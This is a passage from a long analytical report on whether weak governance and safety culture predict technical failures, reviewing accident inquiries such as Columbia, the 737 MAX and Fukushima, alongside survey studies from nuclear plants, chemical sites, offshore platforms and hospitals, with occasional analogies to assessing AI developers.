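Outside reviewers had already identified NASA's organizational weaknesses. Congressional auditors wrote in 1990 that NASA lacked an independent and effective safety organization. In 1999 a review team warned that NASA was treating past success as a reason to accept more risk. A 2002 task force proposed an independent safety office with the power to stop any launch. But NASA's standing safety panel reviewed the new contract in 1996 and found that it created no unacceptable risks. Even the correct warnings concerned the whole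 organization, so they gave no reason to suspect the foam more than any other part.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor activated software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

An inquiry by the U.S. House Transportation Committee, completed in 2020, traced the design partly to a commercial promise. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX without simulator training, and had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per plane if regulators required that training. This gave managers a strong reason to treat MCAS as a minor change. During development, engineers made the software much more powerful but let it act on a single sensor, although the plane carried two, so it had no backup if that sensor failed.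 Boeing also persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, which left crews unprepared to respond when it malfunctioned. Boeing's board had no committee dedicated to airplane safety until after the second crash.

The public could have known that the FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, but not that 39 percent of those employees reported undue pressure in a 2016 internal survey, or that an engineer had asked in 2015 whether one failed sensor could endanger the plane. After the first crash, technical evidence was far more useful than any fact about Boeing's management. FAA analysts estimated in December 2018 that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the plane keep flying.

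### Fukushima

The public knew of misconduct by TEPCO, the operator of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, years before the plant's 2011 meltdowns. In a scandal that broke in 2002, TEPCO confessed to giving its regulator false reports 29 times from 1988 to 1998 and to fraud during safety inspections of the plant itself. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014), written by a committee of the U.S. National Academies, cites these admissions as evidence of a deficient safety culture. The committee found that TEPCO and its regulator had stated a commitment to safety but failed to act promptly on better earthquake and tsunami standards. It also pointed to the regulator's lack of independence from the industry.

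TEPCO's dishonesty was a fair warning about its safety work, but no one could have used it to predict which plant would fail. The company also ran Fukushima Daini, about seven miles from Fukushima Daiichi. The same tsunami flooded Daini, but its reactors did not melt down, partly because one outside power line survived.

### Starting from the accident

The investigators found bad governance in all of these cases, but like Turner, they started from disasters and near-disasters. The table below uses invented numbers for 1,000 plants over ten years to show how much choosing cases by their outcome can hide.

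| | Major accident | No major accident | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poor governance | 4 | 396 | 400 |
| Sound governance | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Total | 4 | 996 | 1,000 |

Investigators would find poor governance at all four plants that had accidents. Yet 99 percent of the badly governed plants had no accident, and the correlation between poor governance and accidents is only about 0.08. Poor governance is 2.5 times as common among plants with accidents as among those without.

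If 900 of the 1,000 plants had been badly governed, that likelihood ratio would fall to about 1.1, and knowing that a plant was badly governed would barely help an outsider predict an accident. The four inquiry reports could be the same in either case. To tell which case is true, someone has to find out how common poor governance is at plants that had no accident.

The inquiries seldom provide that number, but the CSB cites one. It listed several organizational causes of the Texas City explosion, including BP's failure to assess how reorganizations and staff changes would affect safety. It also cites a survey in which only 44 percent of chemical companies' procedures for reviewing changes covered organizational changes. If the other 56 percent also failed to assess these changes, the likelihood ratio for that failure could be at most about 1.8, even if every company that had an explosion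 shared it. Such a survey would have counted BP among the 44 percent, because Texas City's written policy required these reviews, even though managers generally didn't carry them out.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had never fixed the institutional causes of the Challenger accident. If so, those causes were also present on the 87 missions that landed safely between the two disasters. One loss in 88 flights is a terrible record for a vehicle that carries people, but anyone who had predicted disaster on each flight because of NASA's management would have been wrong about 87 of the 88.

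Counting only accidents, however, makes the link between governance and engineering look weaker than it is. The Baker panel found serious process-safety deficiencies at all five of BP's U.S. refineries, although the other four had no disaster on the scale of Texas City's. Davis-Besse would have counted as a plant without an accident even though it had a hole in its reactor lid. Many of the 396 lucky plants in the table could therefore have dangerous faults. Someone who wants to know whether a system is unsafe, not just whether it will fail this year, should give governance more weight than the accident column suggests.

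It is unclear how much more, because the panel did not compare BP's refineries with a matched set of competitors. It wrote that such deficiencies were not limited to BP, and that other companies also judged process safety by injury rates. BP's five refineries differed from one another. The panel found deficiencies both at Cherry Point, in Washington State, which had a very open and trusting workplace, and at Texas City, which did not.

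### Knowing how it ended

Investigators also know the outcome when they judge the decisions that came before it. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely several outcomes had been. People who had been told that a particular outcome occurred rated it as more likely than people who did not know the result.

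An accident inquiry can make warning signs look more predictive than they were. A refinery produces thousands of memos a year, and after an explosion investigators can pick out the few that seem to predict it. Refineries that never exploded may have similar memos, but nobody has a reason to look for them.

The best protection against hindsight is to rely on judgments that people wrote down before the accident. By that standard, Texas City remains strong evidence. In January 2005, consultants who had surveyed 1,080 employees reported an exceptional fear of catastrophe, along with understaffing, poor training and pressure to put production first. In February, the site's health and safety manager wrote that "we are on the verge of something bigger happening."

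The most quoted warning was justified, but it is less impressive because it roughly predicted that the past would continue. A business plan dated eight days before the explosion said that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months. The site had seen 23 deaths in the previous 30 years, an average of more than one every 18 months.

The same test gives mixed results in the other cases. Reviewers criticized NASA's safety organization years before Columbia, but the 1996 panel approved the contract that investigators later blamed. At Davis-Besse, the regulator had a favorable opinion at the time, which turned out to be wrong.

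The inquiries also confirm one another less than their agreement suggests. The CSB modeled its Texas City investigation on the Columbia board's and quoted that board's argument that investigators should look beyond broken parts and individual mistakes. Leveson advised the Columbia board and then served on the Baker panel. It was sensible to look for organizational causes, but investigators who look for them in an organization of any size will probably find some. The lawsuits over OpenAI's agents have a similar weakness as evidence, since the lawyers worked back from an attack to the company's culture.

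### Scandals without accidents, and accidents without scandals

A better test would start with organizations known to have bad governance and ask what happened to their engineering. The bribery cases against Siemens and Rolls-Royce look promising because prosecutors established the misconduct independently of any technical failure. Siemens paid about $1.6 billion to American and German authorities in 2008. Rolls-Royce agreed in 2017 to pay £671 million to British, American and Brazilian authorities over conduct from 1989 to 2013. Neither settlement was about unsafe products, and both companies kept selling complex machines to demanding customers.

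Both companies had engineering problems, however. In 2004, during the years of bribery, Siemens had to warn operators about structural weaknesses in its Combino trams. In November 2010, a Rolls-Royce engine broke apart on a Qantas A380 carrying more than 400 people, all of whom survived. Australian investigators traced the failure to an oil pipe that Rolls-Royce had machined too thin on one side. They also found that factory staff had thought it acceptable not to report faults they considered minor.

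That habit at the factory explains the broken engine much better than bribes paid to win contracts. It also fits the idea that lapses close to the engineering are the informative ones. But technical failures at two companies cannot show whether bribery predicts a higher failure rate than usual. Other engine makers have had serious failures too, including one that killed a passenger on a Southwest Airlines flight in 2018. A fair test would compare failures per flight hour among makers with and without bribery scandals.

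Evidence from nuclear plants comes closer to the missing comparison. Lochbaum describes nine U.S. sites where the regulator found or suspected that workers feared retaliation or that managers neglected safety. Only Davis-Besse came near a major accident. Millstone in Connecticut, Zion in Illinois, and the neighboring Salem and Hope Creek plants in New Jersey had accumulated unresolved safety problems. At South Texas, Susquehanna, Palisades and Watts Bar, Lochbaum reports retaliation, fear, unqualified security staff or schedule pressure, but no comparable physical damage.

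San Onofre in California is harder to classify. In 2010 the regulator warned the plant's owner that workers seemed increasingly reluctant to raise concerns. In 2012 a tube in one of the plant's new steam generators leaked, and the plant never ran again. The main cause was a design error by the manufacturer, Mitsubishi, so the plant workers' reluctance to raise concerns probably had little to do with the fault.

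The nine sites are not a random sample, and Lochbaum chose them to argue that the regulator itself has a poor safety culture. The regulator also intervened at each site, which may have prevented accidents. Still, the amount of fear that workers reported does not match the severity of the damage. At San Onofre, about a quarter of the workers the regulator interviewed expected retaliation against people who took concerns to it. At Davis-Besse, the plant with the worst damage, 7 percent said in 2003 that they could not raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The questions differed, and the Davis-Besse figure dates from after the damage was discovered. But the regulator attributed the damage to managers' failure to fix problems that workers had raised, so an outsider looking only for silenced employees would have missed that plant.

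Davis-Besse is also the clearest case of a well-regarded organization with a serious technical fault. Lochbaum writes that the regulator saw it as the safest plant in its region, if not the country, and moved inspectors' time to other sites. With less inspection, the corrosion had longer to spread.

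## Workforce surveys compared with accident and incident records

Lochbaum's nine nuclear sites were too few to show whether plants with fearful workers or careless managers have more faults. Psychologists have studied a similar question at many more workplaces. They survey employees, whether or not anything has gone wrong where they work, and compare the answers with each workplace's safety record. The surveys measure safety climate, which is how seriously employees say their organization takes safety. Many researchers call it safety culture.

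Because these researchers don't start from a disaster, they avoid the main weakness of the accident inquiries. But the surveys cover only part of what people mean by governance. Employees can tell whether managers fix a hazard or put production first, but few know how well the board oversees the chief executive. A link between workplace climate and safety would therefore support predicting failures from how managers treat safety and the people who raise concerns, but would only weakly support predicting them from a company's ownership, board or broken public promises.

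### Safety climate and injuries

This research usually measures worker injuries, which are common enough to count and which most employers record. Collins and Chaumont Menendez (2024), for example, compare the U.S. Air Force's anonymous climate surveys with its injury numbers. Several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many such studies, have found that workplaces with better climates have fewer injuries.

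*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) reports a correlation of −0.39 between a group's average climate score and its accidents and injuries, across 421 work groups and organizations (−0.34 before adjusting for measurement error). The correlation between each person's own score and that person's own accidents was only −0.14, across more than 27,000 people. One worker's answer depends on temperament and luck as well as on the employer, and averaging many answers removes some of that noise. For the same reason, a pattern across many employees is better evidence for an outsider than one employee's account.

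Workers' discontent doesn't explain the correlation between climate and accidents. Workers who dislike their employer might both rate its climate badly and remember more accidents, so Christian and colleagues compared self-reported accidents with medical and official injury records. At the group level, climate correlated more strongly with the records (−0.42) than with the self-reports (−0.21), although only two studies contributed to the second figure.

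If climate and injuries both follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.39 means that 100 workplaces would divide roughly as follows. About 31 of the 50 with the worse climates would also be in the worse half for injuries, compared with about 19 of the 50 with better climates. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. A bad climate is evidence of a high injury rate, but someone who relied on it alone would misjudge more than a third of the workplaces.

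### Whether the injuries or the bad climate came first

Workers who have just seen a colleague break a leg may decide that their managers don't care about safety, so a correlation of this kind does not show that a bad climate came before the injuries. Beus, Payne and colleagues argued in *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010) that most earlier studies had measured this effect of injuries on workers' views. In 42 of the 53 results they pooled, the injuries came before the survey.

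For groups and organizations, past injuries predicted the climate score with a correlation of −0.29, and the climate score predicted future injuries with a correlation of −0.24. Under the bell-curve assumption, the −0.24 correlation implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.4.

Beus and colleagues call the difference between the two directions very small, and it may not be real. Each figure is based on only ten or eleven results, and their margins of error overlap almost completely. Many of the surveys also included questions about how dangerous the job was, which don't measure climate, since roofing is dangerous even under excellent managers. These questions made up 28 percent of the average survey in the studies of past injuries but only 4 percent in the studies of future ones. Beus and colleagues found that surveys with more of these questions tended to have stronger correlations with past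 injuries, so the extra questions alone could have produced the difference.

Beus and colleagues report that an earlier meta-analysis by the psychologist Sharon Clarke (2006) found the opposite order. Its correlation was −0.22 for studies that counted injuries before the survey and −0.33 for studies that counted them afterwards. But Clarke did not separate studies of individuals from studies of groups, so the two figures are hard to compare.

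Both effects probably exist and are about equally strong. If employees lost faith in their managers after a known accident, an outsider learns less from their discontent, because it partly reflects what the accident already revealed. For example, criticism from OpenAI employees after the Hugging Face attack would be weaker evidence of further faults than the same criticism made before it.

The correlation between climate and later injuries averaged −0.24, but Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.65 to +0.18, depending on the setting. The most consistent predictor was what workers thought of management's commitment to safety. Its correlation with later injuries averaged −0.30, with an estimated range of −0.41 to −0.18, and it was the only aspect of climate whose range excluded zero.

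By contrast, workplaces whose employees gave better ratings to safety procedures or safety communication had slightly more injuries afterwards, with a correlation of +0.19 in both cases. Each figure comes from only four small studies, so the result may be chance, though it is consistent with decoupling between written procedures and daily work.

All of this evidence concerns personal safety. A climate score that predicts injuries need not predict explosions or reactor faults.

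### The attempt to measure management at nuclear plants

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tried for years to measure how management affects process safety. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, its investigators concluded that the main deficiencies in reactor safety were "management problems" rather than hardware problems. The finding was awkward for the NRC, which saw its job as regulating plants, not people. Its officials feared that if they interfered in how a company ran its business, the company would feel less responsible for safety.

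Mishaps at other plants led the agency to put behavioral experts on its review teams and fund researchers at national laboratories and a dozen universities. The researchers hoped to include management in the standard calculation of reactor risk. Engineers make that calculation by estimating how often each pump, valve and operator action fails, then combining the estimates into the chance of a serious accident. If researchers could score a plant's management and show that plants with bad scores had more failures, engineers could use higher failure rates in the calculation for badly managed plants.

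NRC's *Safety Culture* (2002), a review for one of the agency's advisory committees, describes about ten years of work that began at Pacific Northwest Laboratory. Researchers there compared plants' organizational structures with their records, and the results were disappointing. Plants with more levels of management had more hardware failures and were less reliable, but they complied better with regulations. Even operators' exam scores, used to measure training, had no significant correlation with the number of reported events caused by personnel errors.

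A team at Brookhaven National Laboratory studied how people communicated and made decisions, because it thought organization charts were the wrong thing to study. The research took so much labor that the team seems to have collected data at only two nuclear plants and one fossil-fuel plant. It picked the nuclear plants for their excellent safety records, so it could not compare well-managed plants with badly managed ones.

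The review found better, though still flawed, evidence in the chemical industry. At ten plants belonging to one company, nine of ten measures of workers' attitudes correlated with accident rates. But the accident rates came from the same workers' reports, so discontent could have influenced both sets of answers.

The NRC abandoned its research program in the mid-1990s because the results were inconclusive and the industry resisted. It also ended its system for grading plants' performance, which operators had criticized as subjective, and switched to countable indicators such as unplanned shutdowns.

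The near-accident at Davis-Besse in 2002 led the NRC to start assessing management again, but only indirectly, by inferring weaknesses from specific faults. An inspector who finds a fault, such as a worker doing maintenance without an approved work order, can now tag it with an underlying weakness, such as poor control of work. The NRC declares a wider problem if at least four findings in a year have the same tag and it doubts that the plant is dealing with the weakness. Critics of AI developers usually reason in the other direction, inferring faults from poor management.

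### Complaints to the regulator

Critics of AI developers often rely on complaints from employees, and nuclear regulators have unusually good records of similar complaints. The NRC counts "allegations," which are reports that something at a plant is improper or inadequate. They can concern neglected maintenance, retaliation or anything else the agency regulates. Anyone can make one, but many come from plant workers. A sudden increase may mean employees no longer trust their managers to fix problems or are afraid to raise them internally.

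Joe and Blackwood (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture*, tested for the NRC whether allegations predict later problems. For 64 sites between 2001 and 2004, they compared the number of allegations with the number of human-performance problems in the NRC's database, which includes problems documented by the NRC or the plants.

A plant with many problems this year will probably have many next year, with or without complaints. Joe and Blackwood therefore tested whether allegations improved the forecast of next year's problems after accounting for the current year's. The allegations improved it in all three pairs of years. This is close to what an outsider needs, because the allegations came before the problems and added information to the plant's known record.

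In most years, problems at a plant also predicted more allegations the next year, as expected, since employees at a troubled plant have more to complain about. The first result still stands, but complaints and problems reinforce each other, and neither is simply the cause.

The paper calls the study preliminary. It reports that the links were statistically significant but not how large they were, so readers cannot calculate a likelihood ratio from it. The method also assumed that the counts vary about as much as independent random events would. Counts of problems at industrial plants often vary more than that, which can make a weak link look more certain than it is.

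A more serious problem is that allegations attract inspectors. The NRC follows up on complaints, and an inspector who spends longer at a plant will probably document more problems there. Allegations could then predict the next year's findings even if the plant was no less safe than others. The same would happen with an AI developer if a whistleblower's complaint led journalists and regulators to examine that company more closely than its competitors. To rule this out, researchers need outcomes that don't depend on how closely a plant or company is examined.

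### The 2010 survey of American nuclear plants

Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) used several outcomes of that kind in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*. Two of the three researchers worked for the NRC and the other for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry body whose event reports Reason had used. In summer 2010, the institute invited about 100 randomly selected people at each site to take a survey. It received 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, covering 97 percent of the country's operating nuclear plants. Respondents rated statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" on a seven-point scale.

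Morrow and colleagues averaged the answers at each site and compared the scores with 11 measures of performance in 2010 and again in 2011. The table gives the correlations for the overall score. On every measure a higher number is worse, so a negative correlation means sites with better survey scores performed better. A dagger marks statistically significant results, which would be unlikely if there were no real link.

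| Measure of performance | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37† | −0.27† |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27† | −0.45† |
| Lost production from unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31† |
| Events due to human error | −0.36† | −0.22 |
| Worker accident rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |
| Allegations to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36† |
| Inspection findings with a tag for an underlying weakness | −0.39† | −0.20 |
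| Findings with a tag for human performance | −0.28† | −0.12 |
| Findings with a tag for failing to identify or fix problems | −0.37† | −0.27† |
| Wider problems that the NRC had declared | −0.23 | −0.26† |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30† |

The significant correlations range from about −0.26 to −0.45, so the survey score and these measures shared between 7 and 21 percent of their variance. Assuming a bell curve, as before, these correlations correspond to likelihood ratios of roughly 1.4 to 1.9.

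Chance alone would produce about one significant result among the 22 comparisons in the table, and Morrow and colleagues found 13. Luck could explain any single result, but not the whole pattern. Several of the measures count the same inspection findings in different ways, however, so the 13 results are not all independent.

It is less clear how well the survey predicts later performance. Only three of the 11 measures correlated significantly with the overall survey score in both years. Morrow and colleagues conclude that the survey matched performance in the same year more strongly and consistently than performance a year later. The overall scores give this conclusion only limited support, because the average correlation was nearly the same in both years (about −0.26 in 2010 and −0.27 in 2011).

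The decline is clearer in a second analysis, which divided the survey into nine topics and used all of them together. The topics were significantly linked to five of the measures in 2010 but only two in 2011. For most measures, they accounted for 23 to 52 percent of the differences between sites in 2010. With nine topics and only 63 sites, chance alone would produce about 15 percent. A standard correction for this reduces the range to between 10 and 43 percent.

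In both years, earlier shutdowns may have influenced the survey answers. The 2010 figures cover the whole calendar year, so they include some shutdowns that happened before the survey. The 2011 shutdowns all came afterwards, but Morrow and colleagues, unlike Joe and Blackwood, did not control for earlier performance. Frequent shutdowns in 2010 might have demoralized a plant's staff, and the plant might then have gone on having shutdowns in 2011 for purely technical reasons. In that case, both the survey and the 2010 shutdowns would have predicted the 2011 shutdowns.

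Several measures also depend on opinions about management. Inspectors decide whether to tag a finding with an underlying weakness, and they talk to many of the people who took the survey. A correlation between survey scores and tagged findings may mainly show that workers and inspectors had the same view of the managers. The number of allegations also depends partly on how employees feel.

The physical measures are therefore the best evidence in the study. Workers' opinions of management do not affect the concentration of impurities in a plant's systems, yet this measure had the strongest correlation in the table. Unplanned shutdowns, also an objective measure, had significant correlations in both years. These results support a real link between what workers say about an organization and how its equipment performs. But impurity levels differed very little between sites, so even a strong correlation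 with them may correspond to a small difference in safety.

The worker accident rate was the only measure without a significant correlation in either year. Morrow and colleagues suggest that it is less relevant to safety culture than the other measures, which would fit what happened at Texas City. But the evidence is thin, because the 2011 correlation of −0.25 narrowly missed the significance threshold and was almost as strong as the −0.26 for wider problems, which met it. The result also conflicts with the meta-analyses, which found a link between climate and injuries in other industries.

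### What the nuclear workers were asked about

Some of the nine topics were more informative than others. Scores on decision-making, which covered whether the site took a cautious approach to nuclear safety, correlated significantly in 15 of the 22 comparisons. Scores on questioning attitude, such as whether staff promptly report conditions that could affect safety, did so in 14, and scores on management's commitment to safety in 13. Scores on willingness to raise concerns correlated significantly in only six.

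This finding is mildly surprising for anyone who regards silencing staff as the most telling lapse. It doesn't show that fear is harmless, because sites differed less clearly in their answers on this topic, which makes any correlation harder to detect, and people who are afraid to speak up may also be afraid to admit it in a survey their employer has endorsed. Still, the finding is consistent with Davis-Besse, where workers had raised problems that managers failed to fix. Outsiders assessing a company should ask whether it fixes the problems its engineers raise, as well as whether it listens to them.

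The least useful topic was workers' personal responsibility for safety. Almost everyone strongly agreed with statements such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns," and the average score was 6.54 out of 7. Strong agreement therefore does little to distinguish safer sites from less safe ones (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). The same is presumably true of an AI company's statement that it takes safety seriously.

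### Process incidents at chemical plants

Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, compared survey answers directly with spills, fires and property damage in the chemical industry. They used a 2007 survey of 7,728 employees at 62 sites of one multinational manufacturer, and counted each site's incidents in the year before and the year after. Studying a single company has the advantage that every site had the same top management and the same definition of an incident, but the study can show only differences between sites, not whether the company as a whole was well governed.

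The survey had 12 items on process safety, including some from the Baker panel's survey of BP's refineries. Payne and colleagues correlated each item with the following year's incidents, divided into three kinds and four levels of severity. Of the 144 correlations, five were statistically significant, fewer than the seven or so expected by chance.

All five correlations involved one of two survey items, either whether the site did a good job of routine housekeeping or whether managers promptly corrected health and safety problems. All five were also in the expected direction. The two strongest both involved housekeeping. They were −0.42 for more serious environmental incidents and −0.44 for small fires and explosions, which are hard to dismiss as luck even among 144 attempts.

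The item on whether site management focused on process safety in its audits and inspections did not predict later incidents, with 12 correlations ranging from −0.04 to +0.07. Payne and colleagues suggest that some items did not predict incidents because the company was so well run that its sites hardly differed. That explanation doesn't fit this item, because sites differed more on it than on housekeeping.

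A more likely explanation is that workers can see a dirty floor or a broken gauge but can only guess how carefully managers conduct an audit. The audits may also have had little effect on the plant. Either way, the result is a reason not to assume that visible attention from management means safe equipment. It doesn't contradict the finding by Beus and colleagues that management's commitment predicts injuries, because a single question about audits is a narrow test of commitment.

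Even the housekeeping result is ambiguous. Sites with poor housekeeping also had more incidents in the year *before* the survey, and a plant that leaks is hard to keep clean. Poor housekeeping may therefore be partly a result of earlier leaks rather than a separate predictor of new ones. Incidents that caused more than $150,000 in damage were too rare to analyze, so the study can't show whether any of the 12 items predicts the most serious accidents.

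### Leaks on offshore platforms

Norwegian researchers could study a better outcome, oil and gas leaks on offshore platforms. Any leak can ignite and start a major accident, and companies have reported leaks to the authorities since 1996. Since 2002, the authorities have also had results from a questionnaire for everyone who works offshore, covering the working environment, organizational culture and perceived risk.

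Earlier attempts to connect the different data sources had been inconclusive. *Analysis of root causes of major hazard precursors* (Vinnem, Hestad and colleagues, 2010) was the most extensive attempt up to then, and it found significant correlations between the number of leaks and the climate indicators.

In *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011), Kongsvik and colleagues compared survey answers from 2,188 workers at one company with leaks on 28 installations. Installations with worse safety climate scores had more leaks in the 12 months after the survey, and these scores explained more of the differences in leaks than technical indicators did.

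This result is probably the most favorable for inferring the state of a company's engineering from the state of its organization. The outcome was a process failure rather than an injury, the survey preceded it, and workers' opinions predicted it better than measurements of the hardware did. That last comparison is less impressive if the technical indicators were poor.

But the climate score also correlated with leaks in the previous 12 months. Crews know when their platform has been leaking, which may affect their survey answers, and an old platform may keep leaking whatever its managers do. Researchers would have to control for earlier leaks to show that the survey adds information beyond the platform's leak record.

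The small number of installations is another reason for caution. A simple correlation across 28 installations has to reach about 0.37 to be significant, and one across 13 has to reach about 0.55. Morrow and colleagues describe a 2003 study of 13 offshore installations that found correlations in the expected direction, but none was significant. When the true link is moderate, a small study finds a significant correlation only if it happens to overestimate that link. If significant results are also easier to publish, the published correlations will be too high on average.

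### How quickly the information expires

A survey describes an organization at one moment, but its managers, budgets and equipment change afterward. Beus and colleagues found that safety climate scores predicted injuries less well in studies that counted injuries over longer periods.

Bergman, Payne and colleagues, in *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment* (2014), tried to measure how fast this happens. They seem to have used the same company and 2007 survey as *Leading and lagging*, so their study is not an independent confirmation. But they analyzed the data more carefully. They linked answers from 42 sites in 12 countries to more than 14,000 incident records, from two years before the survey to two years after. They also divided incidents by the number of employees, so that a large site would not look dangerous merely because of its size.

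The study first counted incidents in the month after the survey, then added later months one at a time. Safety climate predicted incidents at several levels of severity, but it predicted the more severe ones for the shortest time, three months. The usual yearly count would have made it seem that climate could not predict severe incidents at all, which may be one reason so few survey items were predictive in the earlier analysis.

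The three-month figure is not precise. Researchers who test many time windows are more likely to find one that works by chance, and there are so few severe incidents that a handful could change the result. In an earlier study of hospital work groups, which Bergman and colleagues discuss, climate in the second year was related to accidents in the fifth year but not in the third or fourth, which doesn't fit a relationship that fades steadily.

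Even so, both the injury studies and the chemical company's records suggest that this kind of evidence loses value with time. Outsiders often learn of a governance lapse at an AI developer long after it happened, when the company has replaced the models it was building at the time. The lapse is still informative if the same managers, deadlines and budgets remain in place, which outsiders have to check.

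## Boards, owners and financial pressure

Researchers can learn little from workforce surveys about what directors, owners and lenders demand of managers, so they have to measure boards and finances directly to find out whether these affect safety. Most studies of boards come from hospitals, because hospitals are numerous and governments often publish their death rates. Studies of owners and finances cover nuclear plants, factories, airlines and mines. Some follow the same sites before and after a change, which gives better evidence that the change affected safety.

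### Hospital boards

*Hospital Board and Management Practices are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance* (Tsai, Jha and colleagues, 2015) compared survey answers from boards and front-line managers at hospitals in the United States and England with the quality of care. Hospitals with better management practices gave better care, and hospitals with higher-rated boards had better management. The links were fairly specific; for example, managers monitored quality better where boards paid more attention to clinical quality.

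Relias Media, a healthcare publisher, reports that management scores averaged 2.98 on a five-point scale at hospitals with above-median boards and 2.70 at the others. A board score one standard deviation higher went with a management score 0.297 standard deviations higher. (On a bell curve, about two-thirds of hospitals lie within one standard deviation of the average.) That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3, or a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, meaning that weak boards are about 1.5 times as common at hospitals with weak management as at other hospitals.

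But boards may affect patient care only through managers. If so, and if management's correlation with the quality of care is also 0.3, the correlation between boards and care is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the likelihood ratio is about 1.1. A researcher would need nearly 1,000 hospitals to have a good chance of detecting a correlation that weak.

*Do Hospital Boards matter for better, safer, patient care?* compared board members' ratings of their own boards with a national staff survey and 13 measures of safety and quality. In questionnaires, 334 board members at 95 English hospital trusts rated their boards on 65 statements about matters such as strategy and how well the board understood the organization.

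In hospitals whose boards scored as more competent, more staff said they would feel safe raising a concern, and more were confident that the hospital would address it. The links with the other seven staff measures, such as whether the hospital blamed people for errors, were also in the expected direction but not significant. Of the 13 safety and quality measures, only the rate of infection with the bacterium *C. difficile* was significantly linked to the board's overall score. Testing 13 measures would produce at least one such result by chance about half the time.

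This null result is weak evidence against a small effect, because across 95 hospitals a simple correlation has to reach about 0.20 to be significant. The study would probably have missed a correlation of 0.09. Board members may also rate themselves inaccurately. The Incidental Economist's *Quality in the board room—not just the operating room—can save lives* (2015) reports that boards at more than half of low-quality American hospitals thought their hospital's quality was above average. Still, if boards had a large effect on patient safety, the study should have detected some of it. The study suggests that outsiders can learn more from a weak board about how a hospital treats staff who speak up than about what happens to its patients.

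### Committees, expertise and other features of a board

A board's structure and agenda are easier to check than its competence. The review *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety* describes a 2009 study in which Jiang and colleagues compared 490 American hospitals. Hospitals with a board committee on quality, the nearest equivalent to an industrial company's safety committee, averaged 6.2 on a combined measure of patient deaths, compared with 7.9 for hospitals without one. Hospitals whose board meetings had a specific agenda item on quality averaged 6.5, compared with 8.6 for the others.

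These differences are large, but an agenda item by itself is unlikely to save a quarter of the patients who would otherwise die. A hospital that already takes quality seriously is more likely to create a committee, put quality on the agenda and do many other things that help patients. Jiang and colleagues also found features with no significant link to deaths. One was a requirement to tell the board about corrective action after patients came to harm, which outsiders might expect to be among the most important. Hospitals with this requirement had a slightly worse score, 7.0 compared with 6.6.

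In a broader search, the Governance Institute, which advises hospital boards, matched 540 boards' answers about 95 practices to Medicare's quality scores. It found that 27 practices had a significant link to better performance, which is more than chance would produce. But most of the practices it thought worth asking about had no such link.

Some evidence links board expertise to better care. *Do Hospital Boards matter for better, safer, patient care?* cites earlier research in which English hospitals whose boards had a high proportion of doctors had the best quality of care. The evidence on a board's independence from management is more indirect. The Incidental Economist describes work by the economist Jonathan Kalodimos, who measured a board's control over management by its involvement in setting pay. Hospitals whose boards had more control had fewer deaths from heart attacks.

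Outside hospitals, *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Wowak, Ball and colleagues, 2021) examined how board membership related to product recalls at medical companies. Companies with women on the board announced the most serious recalls 28 days sooner than companies with all-male boards, and they announced 120 percent more recalls of the least serious kind. This more naturally suggests that these boards were quicker to admit faults that other companies left on the market than that they made products worse. The study links board membership to safety decisions, but it does not show a link to better engineering.

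### Management and heart-attack deaths

The evidence is stronger for management than for boards. *Management practices and the quality of care in cardiac units* (McConnell, Lindrooth and colleagues, 2013) scored 597 American cardiac units on 18 practices, such as standardizing care and tracking performance. Higher-scoring units did better on all six measures of whether patients received the recommended care, and fewer of their heart-attack patients died within 30 days. The scores were not significantly linked to readmission rates.

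Bradley, Curry and colleagues (2012, *Hospital strategies for reducing risk-standardized mortality rates in acute myocardial infarction*) surveyed 537 hospitals to find which particular practices were linked to fewer heart attack deaths. They compared the answers with 30-day death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Pierson (2012, *Hospital Cultural and Organizational Characteristics Correlate with Important Mortality Differences*) reports that the average rate was 15.4 percent and that hospitals ranged from 11.5 to 21.7 percent.

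| Practice | Difference in death rate (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| Both doctors and nurses lead efforts to improve care, not nurses alone | −0.88 |
| Clinicians have encouragement to solve problems creatively | −0.84 |
| Clinicians meet monthly with ambulance staff to review cases | −0.70 |
| A cardiologist is always on site | −0.54 |
| Intensive-care nurses do not also cover the catheterization laboratory | −0.44 |

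A difference of 0.84 percentage points is about one death for every 120 patients. Surprisingly, encouraging people to solve problems had a stronger link to survival than having a heart specialist in the building at all hours. If the figures are right, an outsider could learn more from a hospital's working habits than from whether it has this expensive resource.

That comparison may be unreliable, however, because the hospitals answered the survey between April and December 2010, after the deaths, which occurred in 2008 and 2009. One person, usually the one most involved in improving heart-attack care, coordinated each hospital's answers, and Medicare was already publishing death rates. Someone who knew that the hospital was doing well may have described its culture more favorably. This halo effect, in which a general impression of an organization influences every separate rating, would affect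 a question about encouragement much more than a question about whether a cardiologist is on site.

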